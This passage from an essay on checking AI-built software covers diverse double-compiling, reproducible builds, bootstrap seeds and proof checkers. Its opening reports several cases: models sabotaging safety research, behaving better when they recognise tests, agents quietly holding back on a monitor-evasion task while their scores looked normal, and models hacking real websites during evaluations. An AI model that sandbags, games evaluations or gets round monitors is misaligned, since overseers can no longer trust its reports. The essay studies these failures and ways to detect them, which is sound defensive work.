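The UK's AI Security Institute has tested whether models sabotage safety research they are asked to do. Mowshowitz reports that it found Opus 4.6 much less likely to do so than Opus 4.5. This is encouraging, but Opus 4.6 was also better at recognising an evaluation when testers asked it about one, so some of the improvement might be due to the model behaving better when it is tested.

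Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, placed leading models in high-stakes simulated workplaces. In some of their case studies, models covertly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Mislabelling is the closer parallel to a corrupted evaluation, because a grader's job is to attach labels that other people act on. The cases show that current models can behave this way, but they give little evidence of how often models would do so in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the situations to bring out failures.

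### Three days before anyone read the notebook

Anthropic has also described a case of models holding back on safety research. Several Claude agents took part in an experiment to find training data that would look harmless to automated monitors but make a model misaligned. They shared a notebook and submitted their data to an automated scoring system.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog yage.ai, describes how one agent wrote in its reasoning that the task amounted to optimising data to get past safety monitoring. The agent accepted that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting, but it stopped looking for new techniques and only refined old ones. It recorded that decision in the notebook, and other agents then did the same. The scores continued to look normal. After three days, someone thought progress was slower than expected and found the explanation in the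 notebook.

The agents didn't falsify a score or alter the scoring system. Mowshowitz thinks the episode was probably a failure of process, perhaps combined with a lack of trust, and points out that Anthropic had asked for something with obvious potential for harm. He thinks a model that is going to refuse should be free to do so openly. His account of the agents' motives seems right, but the equipment still performed poorly, because the automated scores measured the quality of the data the agents submitted, not whether they were still attempting the task.

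It also weakens one of Anthropic's arguments for low risk. The company reasons that a moderate slowdown in safety research would not be critical, that a severe one would be obvious, and that its researchers remain involved and sceptical. In this case a sceptical researcher noticed after three days, because the agents had written down what they were doing. Anthropic worries that noticing would be much harder if future agents left no such note.

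These models' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable record. During several training runs, Anthropic accidentally let the grading process see a model's private reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that earns higher grades. Mowshowitz reports the company's estimates that this happened in 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic believes the leak made Mythos Preview's reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. The company had more than once thought the problem was solved before finding further leaks.

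### No publicly known case of a secretly biased evaluation

As of December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a model secretly biasing the tools that evaluated it. The simulated sabotage is the closest example, but it took place in invented situations. In the notebook case, the agents were doing real research but left an account of their decision. Mowshowitz mentions a series of failures at OpenAI that led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says they corrupted the training pipeline and, in effect, safety research with it. By his description, this was a side effect of other behaviour, not an attempt to pass a test.

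This lack of cases is less reassuring because developers can be slow to notice when their evaluations go wrong. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only through a large retrospective review, prompted by the events at OpenAI. In a later post, Anthropic said that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents, but that secure infrastructure is only one layer of defence and Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail.

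From May 2025 to April 2026, an unnoticed configuration error kept a classifier for biological-weapons risks from running on conversations with the contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a setting for internal testing had turned off both blocking and logging, which affected about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. When Anthropic investigated, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations it had kept, and staff read 62 that the model had flagged. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help, but that conclusion depends on how many dangerous conversations the model failed to flag.

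## Can a second, independent toolchain expose a corrupted one?

People who doubt a tool can have another tool do the same job and compare the results. This is difficult with compilers because two good compilers rarely produce the same executable from the same source code. They may choose different instructions or order the data differently, so a difference between their outputs doesn't mean that either compiler is corrupt.

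Diverse double-compiling addresses the problem by compiling twice. Henry Spencer posted the idea in a few sentences in 1998. Wheeler later developed it, proved the conditions under which it works and tried it on four compilers.

### Compiling twice

Besides the suspect executable, the method needs the suspect's source code and a second compiler of unrelated origin. It also needs the source code of the suspect's parent, the compiler that supposedly built it. The parent is often an earlier version of the same compiler, and its source code may even be identical to the suspect's. The procedure has three steps:

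1. Compile the parent's source code with the second compiler. Call the result stage 1.
2. Compile the suspect's source code with stage 1. Call the result stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with the suspect executable, bit for bit.

Comparing stage 1 with the original parent executable would be no use, because different compilers produced them and they would almost certainly differ even if neither was corrupted. But both are supposed to be executables of the same program, so they should behave the same way. Wheeler's example is a short C program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into two different files, but both will print 4. Here the program is a compiler and its output is another executable, so the two versions of the parent should produce identical files from the suspect's source code.

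Suppose investigators had the corrupted 12,918-byte compiler that Cox built from Thompson's code, the clean source code, and an unrelated C compiler. They could first compile the clean source with the unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler, stage 1, would be clean whatever its size, because the unrelated compiler has no rule for recognising Thompson's. When stage 1 compiled the same source, it should produce the clean 10,724-byte executable, and the difference between that and the 12,918-byte compiler would expose the attack.

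The investigators could instead use the second compiler for everything, but then they would depend on it as completely as they did on the first. It might also be too slow or too limited for everyday work. If they use it only as a check, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers.

### What Wheeler proved

Wheeler calls the second compiler "trusted", but it only has to translate one program correctly, the parent's source code. It can have bugs, produce slow code or even put back doors into other programs. The investigators must also be able to trust the computer they use, the program that compares the files and the way they obtained them.

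In simplified notation, the two compilations are:

stage 1 = compile(parent's source, second compiler)

stage 2 = compile(suspect's source, stage 1)

Wheeler's first proof shows that if stage 2 is identical to the suspect executable, the suspect does exactly what its source code specifies. He assumes that the second compiler translates the parent's source code accurately, and that this source code describes a compiler that can translate the suspect's source code accurately. Stage 1 therefore translates the suspect's source code accurately, and stage 2 is the result of that translation. If the suspect executable is identical to stage 2, it is also an accurate translation of its source code.

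That result would have little practical value if honest compilers often failed the test. The second proof shows that an honest compiler always passes if some further conditions hold. The suspect must have come from its stated parent and source code, and the parent executable must correspond to its own source code. The parent must also be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and its source code must not rely on features that vary between compilers or machines. The third proof shows that the parent executable corresponds to its source code if an earlier compiler translated that code accurately, which makes this condition easier to confirm.

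A mismatch therefore means at least one assumption is false, but it doesn't identify which. The suspect toolchain may be corrupt, or someone may have used the wrong version of a library. Even a few unused bytes at the end of a file would cause a mismatch, though they wouldn't affect what the program does.

Wheeler had an automated prover find the proofs and a separate program check every step, so a logical error is unlikely. It is less certain that the assumptions hold for a particular compiler on a particular day.

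### Trials on four compilers

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with the much larger GCC as the second compiler. The files didn't match. After a long search he found two causes, neither malicious. A bug in the way tcc handled some 8-bit numbers made it use six-byte instructions where three bytes were enough. tcc also left two spare bytes unset when it stored a certain kind of number, so their contents varied. After he patched tcc to avoid both problems, the files were identical.

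Wheeler next tested two Lisp compilers, one correct and one deliberately corrupted, which a researcher named Goerigk had written to study the attack. Both could reproduce themselves from the correct source code, so the corrupted one passed the usual self-test. Diverse double-compiling produced a match for the correct compiler but not for the corrupted one. Wheeler could see from the lines that differed that the corrupted compiler was checking for a login program.

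Wheeler used GCC to test whether the method would work on a large, widely used compiler. He and a colleague tried to check the copy supplied with Fedora, a version of Linux, but its distributor had not recorded enough about how it was built. Wheeler therefore built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4 and used Intel's compiler for the check. The executables contained the name of the directory in which he had built them, so he had to use the same name both times, but the files still differed. He eventually discovered that GCC's build instructions reused a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, which left code from two compilers in the finished program. When he corrected this, the files matched.

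These trials showed that the method is practical and very sensitive. The proofs are a better argument than the trials that it would catch an unknown attack, since only one of the four compilers was corrupt and Wheeler knew which one.

The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler from which people can build a whole operating system, have since used the method. They got identical results with three versions of GCC on three Linux distributions, and later with tcc. In *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler welcomes this as the first publicly acknowledged use of the method on a real compiler by anyone but him. He adds that it increased confidence only to a limited extent, because the checking systems had so much in common.

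### Reproducible builds

Wheeler could not check Fedora's compiler because he could not repeat its build. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions can produce an identical file. Diverse double-compiling needs this property because otherwise an uncorrupted compiler may fail the comparison over a trivial difference, such as the date it was compiled. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) lists timestamps as the most common obstacle to reproducibility, followed by directory names.

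Debian, one of the main Linux distributions, has nearly solved the problem. By Levsen's figures from May 2026, 97.2% of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in its next release were reproducible. That month the release team started blocking new packages that couldn't be reproduced and existing ones that had stopped being reproducible (Gevers 2026, *bits from the release team*). The team still allows exceptions.

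Python, in which people write much of their AI software, is far behind. The Reproducible Builds project (2026) summarises a study by Dietrich and colleagues of 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. Only 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilds from two automated tools were identical to the published packages. The researchers then wrote a program to ignore differences they considered harmless, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds made from equivalent source code. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, notes that PyPI still has no defined way to do reproducible builds.

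Software can also stop being reproducible over time. The same report describes an attempt to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the distributor F-Droid had confirmed as reproducible. The researchers could still rebuild 83% of them, and 94% of those were identical, which is about 78% of the total. Most failures happened because other software needed for the build was no longer available. If the chemical plant's owner wants inspectors to be able to recheck a certificate in ten years, the owner should archive the build tools and libraries as well as the source code.

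Reproducible builds don't detect Thompson's attack on their own. If everyone rebuilds a program with the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted file. Debian's rebuilding service deliberately repeats Debian's normal build process, so it is good at exposing tampering on a single build machine but would miss an attack hidden in the compiler that all the machines use.

### How an attacker could beat the comparison

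Wheeler's proofs imply that an attacker can defeat the test only by making one of their assumptions false. The crudest way is to take over the computer that runs the test and replace stage 2 with a copy of the suspect just before the comparison. Investigators can guard against this by using an isolated machine.

A corrupted operating system could supply a clean compiler when someone copied the file for inspection but run a different one when someone compiled a program. Wheeler suggests shutting down the suspect machine and reading its disk directly. Investigators could also treat the operating system as part of the "compiler" and test the two together, if they had the source code for both.

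The most serious possibility is that the attacker has corrupted the second compiler in the same way. If the second compiler inserted the same lines as Thompson's did, stage 1 would contain the attack and pass it to stage 2, which would match the corrupted suspect exactly.

Wheeler thinks it would be extremely hard for an attacker to corrupt the second compiler too. The attacker doesn't know which compiler the investigators will choose, so would have to corrupt many of them, and each would have to recognise the others. The investigators can choose after the attack has taken place, and they can also repeat the test with several compilers, or write one and keep it secret. This reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to protect everything and the attacker needs only one weakness.

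Wheeler's argument is persuasive when separate organisations write the compilers. It is less persuasive if those organisations all use the same AI model to maintain their compilers, because the model would then have access to many compilers without breaking into any. To defeat the comparison, the model would still need to corrupt them with exactly the same effect, which separate sessions are unlikely to do by chance.

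An attacker can also exploit the timing of the checks. In what Wheeler calls a "pop-up" attack, someone adds malicious code to one version of a compiler's source and removes it from the next. The later source is clean, but the compiler built from it may still be corrupt because the bad version compiled it. Testing only the first version would miss this, so Wheeler recommends repeating the test for every release.

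### Faithful translations of bad source code

Even a perfect match shows only that an executable follows its source code. Wheeler mentions a 2016 discovery that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-reporting code to the programs it compiled. Diverse double-compiling would not normally detect this, because if the compiler's source code contains an instruction to add something, an executable that adds it is a correct translation. Wheeler claims only that, after a match, people can learn what a compiler does by reading its source code, which is much easier than reading an executable.

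Diverse double-compiling was what Thompson's victims needed, but it would not help the plant, because the half-second average is in the sensor's source code. Engineers could apply the technique to every compiler there and get a match each time, and the controller would still pass.

Source code can also mislead the people who read it. Programmers hold contests to write code that looks innocent but does something malicious. Wheeler thinks simple measures, such as automatically reformatting the code before anyone reads it, would expose many of the published examples. But these measures would not help detect an undisguised instruction like the half-second average.

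### A second analysis script for the plant

The plant could apply the same idea one step earlier, to check whether source code follows a written specification. It would keep the raw log and hire an unrelated firm to write a second analysis script. The firm would work from the same specification as the AI, without seeing the first script or its results, and preferably in a different programming language, so that one corrupted compiler or interpreter could not affect both scripts. An inspector would run both scripts on the same log and compare the answers.

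Comparing two scripts can't reveal an error that entered the data before the plant saved it, so the value of this check depends on what the plant means by "raw". If the plant keeps only the half-second averages, both scripts will report a maximum of 9.94 bar. If it also keeps the sensor's voltage, sampled 100 times a second before any averaging, the spike of a fifth of a second fills 20 samples, and a script that works from the voltages will report 10.6 bar.

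The specification matters as much. The AI's script discards any reading stuck at 12 bar, the top of the sensor's range. If the specification only requires removing "faulty readings", the second firm may keep those readings as a warning, in which case the scripts will disagree. But if the AI helped draft the specification and it defines such readings as faulty, both scripts will discard them. Engineers who understand the reactor should therefore write that rule before anyone writes a script.

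If the scripts agree, the result for that week probably doesn't come from a mistake or trick in just one of them. This is much weaker evidence than a match in diverse double-compiling. Wheeler's two routes run the same source code on one known input, so he can prove that honest results will be identical. The plant's scripts are separate programs that must handle any log, and programmers working separately sometimes make the same mistakes. Inspectors can learn more by running both scripts on old logs and on invented logs with short spikes, missing data and stuck readings.

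If the scripts disagree, one of them may be wrong, or the specification may be ambiguous. To find out, the inspectors can have each script list the readings it discarded and look for the first reading on which the lists differ. They should then decide from the specification whether to discard that reading, without considering which answer would let the controller pass. They should also keep the original outputs on file. If the second firm revises its script until it gets 9.94, the agreement is no evidence that 9.94 is correct.

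The inspector also has to know that the log is the original. *Reproducible Builds* quotes Colin Winter of Markovian Protocol, who points out that most record-keeping rules, including those in the EU's AI Act, require companies to keep logs but don't require that an outsider be able to verify them. The plant could partly address this by sending an outside body a cryptographic hash of each day's log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash would expose later changes but would not show whether the recorder had stored the right numbers.

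### When the answers can't match exactly

Some tools give statistical answers. Suppose each script runs its own simulation of 10,000 weeks at the plant to estimate how often the pressure exceeds 10 bar in a week. The first script's answer is 1.2% and the second's is 1.5%. They used different random numbers, so some difference is normal. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two estimates and *n* is the number of weeks in each simulation, the standard error of the difference is:

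√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

The standard error of the gap is 0.16 percentage points, so the gap of 0.3 points is about 1.8 standard errors and could easily be chance. If each script had simulated 100,000 weeks and given the same answers, the gap would be nearly six standard errors and would need an explanation.

Before they see the results, the inspectors should decide how large a difference they will accept. Whatever tolerance they choose, a script that consistently understated the risk by less than that amount would pass. Running more simulations allows a smaller tolerance.

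A better comparison removes the randomness. The plant can generate the simulated weeks once, save them and run both scripts on them. Each script then gives a yes or no for every week, and the inspectors can examine any week where the scripts differ. This also works for AI evaluations, where two graders can score the same saved transcripts. The comparison doesn't test the simulation or the choice of transcripts, because the two tools now share them.

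Software developers make a similar compromise when they can't get two builds to match. Wheeler recommends checking whether the builds are "semantically equivalent", meaning that the remaining differences, such as dates, should not affect how the program normally works. But he assumes that the original source code is harmless and that the danger comes from someone tampering with the build. For instance, he would ignore an extra file called `.gitignore`, because no reasonable program would run it. That assumption is less safe if the suspect system wrote the source code, since it could have written a program that runs the file.

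### A compiler for $20,000

Second implementations used to be expensive, which is one reason people seldom commissioned them, but AI has greatly reduced the cost. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. The agents had no internet access and produced 100,000 lines of Rust code over nearly 2,000 sessions. Their compiler could build a working Linux system for three processor families, and it passed 99% of most standard test suites.

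In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler Clang. Lattner thought Claude's compiler resembled a "competent textbook implementation" more than an experimental research compiler.

Claude's compiler is good enough for diverse double-compiling, which works even if the second compiler is slow and limited. The programs that Claude's compiler produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off, but this would not affect the comparison. An organisation could also commission a new compiler for a single test and keep it secret, as Wheeler suggests, though few could have justified the expense before.

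This compiler would be a poor check on GCC, however. For the demonstration, Carlini used GCC's assembler and linker, the programs that turn a compiler's output into an executable. The compiler also calls GCC for one part of the Linux build on PCs. If GCC's tools were corrupt, they could corrupt the check as well. The compiler also couldn't compile GCC itself, because it only handles C and GCC's source code is now in C++.

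The agents also used GCC to find their mistakes. When they got stuck compiling Linux, Carlini had a test program compile most of the files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault was probably in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. This is an efficient way to debug, and it is unlikely to have copied a hidden back door from GCC into Claude's compiler, because the agents were checking whether Linux worked, not imitating GCC's output byte by byte. The same method would be a bad way to correct the plant's second script. If an AI corrected that script by comparing its answers with the first script's, the two would come to agree even where the first was wrong.

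Carlini says the tests have to be nearly perfect, or Claude will solve the wrong problem. He is also uneasy about programmers deploying software they have never personally verified. A second script that nobody has read can still expose a mistake in the first, because the comparison doesn't require either to be perfect. But if their answers agree, someone should read at least one of the scripts before relying on the result.

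A second script helps much less if the same model writes both. At the plant, the AI did not know about a side reaction that releases gas. If asked for a second script, it would probably treat a reading at the top of the range as a fault again, even in a new session and a different programming language. A model trying to make the controller pass would have an easier task than Wheeler's attacker, because it would not have to guess which check the investigators would use.

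## Can trust be rebuilt from a program small enough to read?

Diverse double-compiling needs a second compiler, which is usually another large executable that nobody has read. Some developers avoid relying on either compiler by starting from a bootstrap seed, a program so short that a person can check every byte. They use the seed to build a slightly better tool, use that tool to build the next, and continue until they have a modern compiler. A back door in the old compiler can't reach the new one, because the old compiler never runs.

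Linux distributions traditionally start from a set of ready-made executables. For GNU Guix, a package manager and Linux distribution, these came to about 250 MB, and its manual describes auditing them as next to impossible. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced that Guix had replaced them with a 357-byte seed, at the root of a graph of more than 22,000 packages.

### From hexadecimal digits to GCC

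The seed, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file, skips any comments and writes each pair as one byte. Its own source code is a list of its bytes, with comments explaining the instructions, so hex0 can build itself. An inspector can check the bytes against the list, and the list against the processor's manual. Other tools can do the same conversion. Faase, in *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*, describes doing it in Brainfuck, a programming language with only eight commands, and getting an identical file.

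Writing programs in hex0 is slow, because the programmer has to work out by hand how many bytes each jump must cover. In the stage0 project, Jeremiah Orians and others wrote a series of tools that take over such chores one at a time. Askayo, Štikonas and colleagues (2021), in *parts.rst*, show how the same jump looks in each language:

| Language | The jump | What the programmer no longer has to do |
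|---|---|---|
| hex0 | `74 14` | Nothing yet: the programmer counts the 20 bytes to skip |
| hex1 | `0F84 %b` | Count bytes, though labels have only one letter |
| hex2 | `74 !loop_options_done` | Manage with one-letter labels |
| M0 | `je %loop_options_done` | Remember the instruction's number |

M0 is a minimal assembler. The developers used its language to write cc_x86, a compiler for a small part of C. cc_x86 compiles just one C program, M2-Planet, which is itself a compiler for a larger part of C. M2-Planet builds GNU Mes, an interpreter for the language Scheme that consists of about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes runs a more complete C compiler, written in Scheme, which compiles TinyCC. TinyCC, the tcc from Wheeler's first trial, supports most of C and can compile an old version of GCC.

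The live-bootstrap project continues from there to a complete Linux system. It can't build a current GCC directly, because versions from 4.8 onwards need a C++ compiler. It first builds GCC 4.0.4, then 4.7.4, the last version written in C, and then 10.4, which belongs to the last series that 4.7 can build. By June 2026, the final compiler in the chain was GCC 15.

Štikonas, Dersey and fosslinux (2021), in *live-bootstrap*, set out to use only source code that people can audit and, wherever possible, that people wrote, so they refuse many files generated by other programs, even text files. This makes Perl awkward to build, since its source code includes files that Perl itself generated. The developers start with the oldest version of Perl 5, which has the fewest such files, rewrite two Perl scripts in another language, and work up through later versions. Attackers have used files like these.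 As Faase explained in *Hackfest, 29 September 2024, 12:00*, the back door that someone added to the compression tool xz in 2024 came from a modified build script found only in the release archives.

### What works in 2026

Nieuwenhuizen (2021), in *wip-full-source-bootstrap*, announced the first working chain from the 357-byte seed in January 2021, about two years before Guix adopted it. Few people do this work. *GNU Mes 0.27.1 released* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) lists 53 commits by four people over a year. The programs lowest in the chain also took a lot of manual work. Andrius Štikonas explains in GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) that the developers first write and test a version for an ordinary assembler, then translate it by hand, in stages, down to hex0.

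In June 2026 a developer announced shpack, which runs the chain from the seeds to GCC 4.7 in two and a half minutes on 64-bit PC and ARM processors, according to the GNU Guix logs. However, shpack needs a running Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. People can build the kernel from a seed only on 32-bit PC processors, where live-bootstrap starts with a tiny boot program that compiles a minimal kernel from hex0 code. That kernel runs the early compilers until they can build Fiwix, a simplified relative of Linux, and Fiwix runs the build until Linux is ready.

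The 357-byte figure understates how much binary code had to be trusted. When Guix adopted its seed, it still ran the first build steps with a 25 MiB executable, more than 70,000 times the size of the seed.

### Go's chain of releases

The developers of the Go programming language follow a simpler rule. Cox explains that they build each compiler with an earlier release and never require a compiler to compile itself. Anyone can start with Go 1.4, whose compiler is written in C, use it to build Go 1.5, use that to build Go 1.6, and so on. Cox argues that this leaves no place for a back door that exists only in an executable.

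He is right about the Go part of the chain, but a C compiler still has to compile Go 1.4. If that compiler recognised Go's source code, it could insert a back door that copied itself into every later release. Go's rule takes much less work than starting from a seed because it leaves the C compiler unchecked. Someone could combine the two methods by building GCC from a seed and using it to compile Go 1.4.

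Ada, a language common in safety-critical software, has no such path. GCC's Ada compiler is itself written in Ada, so people need an existing copy to build a new one. In March 2026 a developer wrote in the GNU Guix logs that nobody had yet found a way around this.

### The computer underneath

A seed doesn't remove the need to trust the computer that runs it. The processor has its own internal code, called microcode, and the machine starts up with firmware from the manufacturer. In the June 2026 logs, a developer using the name roconnor points out that a corrupted kernel could recognise a compiler and add a back door to its output. It could also recognise the program that calculates a file's checksum, or hash, and make it display the expected answer. Orians adds in the same discussion that nobody has yet built firmware and microcode from a trusted seed, so matching results give only "relative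 safety". Preparing the disk also requires other software, and Štikonas and colleagues call this dependence an unsolved problem.

Other developers suggested that a hundred people could run the chain on their own machines and compare checksums. Bitcoin's developers already compare builds in a similar way. Like Debian's rebuilds, such a comparison would miss a flaw that all the machines shared. For now, the full chain including the kernel runs on only one family of processors. Hardware older than the system under suspicion would be a better check. GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2025) also mention a plan in stage0 to build a simple processor, first on a programmable chip and then from basic logic components.

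The chemical plant can probably accept this risk. An AI that designed a pressure sensor and wrote a script is unlikely to have altered a processor that was already on sale. The plant would have more reason to worry if the same model also maintained the computer's firmware or operating system.

### Who reads the source code?

Starting from a seed replaces executables that hardly anyone can read with readable source code. But Debian alone contains about 380 million lines, according to *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software* (Cascadian, 2026). At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one person would need more than a thousand working years to read them.

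Even the bottom of the chain takes a long time to understand. In *Reviewing live-bootstrap*, Faase (2025) describes spending two years studying stage0, which included writing an emulator and programs to trace which files each step used. Faase then began a replacement for Mes, partly because reviewers of Mes have to read its Scheme code as well as the 5,000 lines of C. Faase explains in *MES-replacement project* that the new compiler keeps a reference to each original line of C beside the machine code so that a reader can compare them.

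AI has started to write some of this code. In February 2026 fossy, who maintains live-bootstrap, wrote in the GNU Guix logs that the policy on generated code needed rethinking because whole projects were now AI-written. In March fossy thought a total ban would be futile. The alternative was to make contributors label AI-assisted changes and take responsibility for them, though another developer preferred a ban. By June, according to the GNU Guix logs, Faase had received changes to the Mes replacement that a contributor had made with Claude Code. The contributor had also found a bug in the compiler and wrote shpack, which uses the Mes replacement, so AI-assisted code has probably already reached the lower part of one chain.

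The developers disagree about how much this matters. Orians thinks that code no human wrote should count as precompiled, because whatever generated it could have inserted an attack. Another developer, alganet, asks whether a person can and will maintain the code unassisted. alganet works with AI assistance and admits that some of their own low-level code fails this test, because they don't understand parts of it. roconnor asks whether a human could review the code. This seems the best test of the three, since a reviewer could find a back door in source code, but the code is only safer if somebody actually reviews it.

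AI-written code is also harder to replace than other generated code. If live-bootstrap's developers distrust a generated parser, they can delete it and generate a new one from a human-written grammar. For an AI-written program, the nearest equivalent to that grammar is the prompt. Shape of Code's *investigating an llm generated c compiler* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't released the prompts for Claude's C compiler, and a model given the same prompts might write a different program anyway. Anyone checking such a program has to read the program itself.

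If people have an AI read the program for them, they still have to trust an AI. The plant's inspector wants to check the analysis script because an AI wrote it, and a review by the same AI would be no more independent than a second script from it.

An AI reader can still be useful for finding flaws, because an inspector can check a reported flaw by looking at the line it refers to. The inspector can't confirm a report of no flaws without reading everything, so the plant could let an AI add lines to the list that people examine, but not remove any.

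### How much the plant would have to read

Suppose the plant rebuilt only the analysis script and its parser, which turn the log file into numbers. The following illustrative estimate assumes a reading speed of 200 lines an hour, with 400 lines for the script, 600 for the parser, 15,000 for everything from hex0 to M2-Planet, 20,000 for the Scheme code that comes with Mes, and 5 million for a chain that ends in Python. Guix's figure for the C code in Mes is 5,000 lines. The figure of 52,000 for TinyCC comes from *Single header C99 compiler (TCC)*, a modified copy that covers every processor TinyCC supports, so the plant might need fewer.

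| How the plant builds the script | Lines to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| With an existing compiler, taken on trust | 1,000 | 5 hours |
| In very simple C, with M2-Planet | 16,000 | 80 hours |
| In ordinary C, with TinyCC | 93,000 | 465 hours |
| In Python | About 5 million | 25,000 hours, or 14 working years |

These figures leave out the operating system, the sensor's software and the verifier, and they assume each line is read only once. Faase spent two years on stage0, which suggests that 80 hours would be far too little for a newcomer to understand the tools.

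The choice of language matters a great deal. A script that finds the highest pressure in a log doesn't need Python. If it stored pressures in whole millibars, it wouldn't need decimals either, and M2-Planet might well be enough.

The plant should begin with the 1,000 lines at the top, which are its own script. The rule that discards readings stuck at 12 bar is in that script, not in the compiler. An engineer who knows the reactor could read the script in a day, or write a replacement in perhaps a week or two without asking the AI. Other people may already have reviewed the code beneath it, which is public and the same for everyone who uses it, but nobody outside the plant is likely to read the script.

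## Does a small proof checker remove the need to trust the builder?

The plant's inspector could ask the AI to prove that its work meets the requirement, and then check the proof instead of reading everything the AI wrote. Finding a proof can take years, but a fairly short program can check one, because it only has to confirm that each step follows a permitted rule. The author's motives then matter much less, because a sound checker will reject a bad proof even if its author is dishonest.

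### A certificate for the reactor

A program that supplies evidence with each answer, in a form that makes the answer easy to check, is called a certifying algorithm. Suppose the AI models the steady pressure in the reactor, in bar, as

pressure = 4 + 0.5*h* + 0.25*f*

where *h* is the heater setting and *f* is the feed rate. Two hard-wired limits always apply: *h* ≤ 8 and *h* + *f* ≤ 14. The AI claims that the pressure can't exceed 9.5 bar. The inspector could never try every setting, so the AI supplies a certificate consisting of two multipliers, 0.25 for each limit. The inspector multiplies and adds:

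0.25 × (*h* ≤ 8) gives 0.25*h* ≤ 2

0.25 × (*h* + *f* ≤ 14) gives 0.25*h* + 0.25*f* ≤ 3.5

Together: 0.5*h* + 0.25*f* ≤ 5.5, so the pressure is at most 9.5

The inspector has to confirm that neither multiplier is negative, that the left-hand sides add up to the variable part of the pressure formula, and that the arithmetic is right. The inspector doesn't need to know how the AI found the multipliers. If the AI offered 0.2 and 0.25 to support a claimed maximum of 9.1 bar, the left-hand sides would add up to 0.45*h* + 0.25*f*. That doesn't match the formula, so the inspector would reject the certificate.

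Without a certificate, the inspector has to trust the whole program that produced the answer. Many verification tools pass their hardest questions to a solver, which searches for a counterexample and may report only that none exists. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a popular solver. The bug could have invalidated the verification of zero-knowledge programs, which let people prove that a calculation is right without revealing its inputs.

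In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same idea to software from strangers and called it proof-carrying code. A computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer works out from the program what has to be true for it to be safe, and checks that the proof establishes this. If someone alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

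The owner doesn't need to know which compiler the supplier used. Whether this protects against Thompson's attack depends on the policy being proved. If the policy covers only memory use, a login program that accepts one extra password can still obey it, and the proof would be valid.

### Why the checker can be small

In the late 1960s the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn started Automath, a project for writing mathematics in a language that a computer could check. Its design led to what is now called the de Bruijn criterion, the requirement that a proof assistant produce complete proofs that a small, separate program can check. The assistant can then be as large and sophisticated as its developers like, since errors in its search for a proof don't matter if the checker catches them.

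The small program, called the proof kernel, confirms that every step of a proof follows one of a few rules, such as the rule that "A" and "A implies B" together give "B". The kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant by John Harrison, is about 400 lines long. Few people would check every step by hand. Harrison (2015), in *Formalization of Mathematics for Fun and Profit*, remarks that probably very few people have studied *Principia Mathematica*, the first sustained formalisation of mathematics, in detail.

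A small proof checker can save a reviewer a lot of reading. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) presents proofs about GPU programs totaling 454 instructions. The proofs take up 34,034 lines, while the hardware model takes up 2,629. A reviewer who trusts the checker can concentrate on the model and the theorem statements, and leave the proof steps to the checker.

*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) separates two questions about such a proof: whether it is a derivation in the stated formal system, and whether what it proves is the claimed theorem. An independent checker can answer the first, but a person has to answer the second by reading the statement and its definitions.

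When a suspect AI supplies the proof, the inspector still relies on several things:

- **The statement.** It has to express what the plant's owner wants. "The averaged reading never exceeds 10 bar" is a different statement from "the pressure never exceeds 10 bar".
- **The axioms.** If they contradict each other, anyone can use them to prove anything.
- **The kernel.** A bug could make it accept a step that breaks the rules.
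- **The compiler and hardware.** They have to run the kernel as its source code specifies.
- **The world model.** In the certificate above, 9.5 bar is the right maximum for the formula. But the formula describes steady pressure, and the real vessel reached 10.6 bar when the valves moved quickly.

Pollack thought his approach was not entirely successful philosophically because machine-checked mathematics, unlike informal mathematics, depends on knowledge about the physical world, such as whether a computer's hardware works properly.

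### False proofs in 2026

Until 2026 the kernel seemed the safest item on the list. For years, people had found very few serious kernel bugs in Lean, a proof assistant widely used to check AI-written mathematics, but then AI models became good at finding them.

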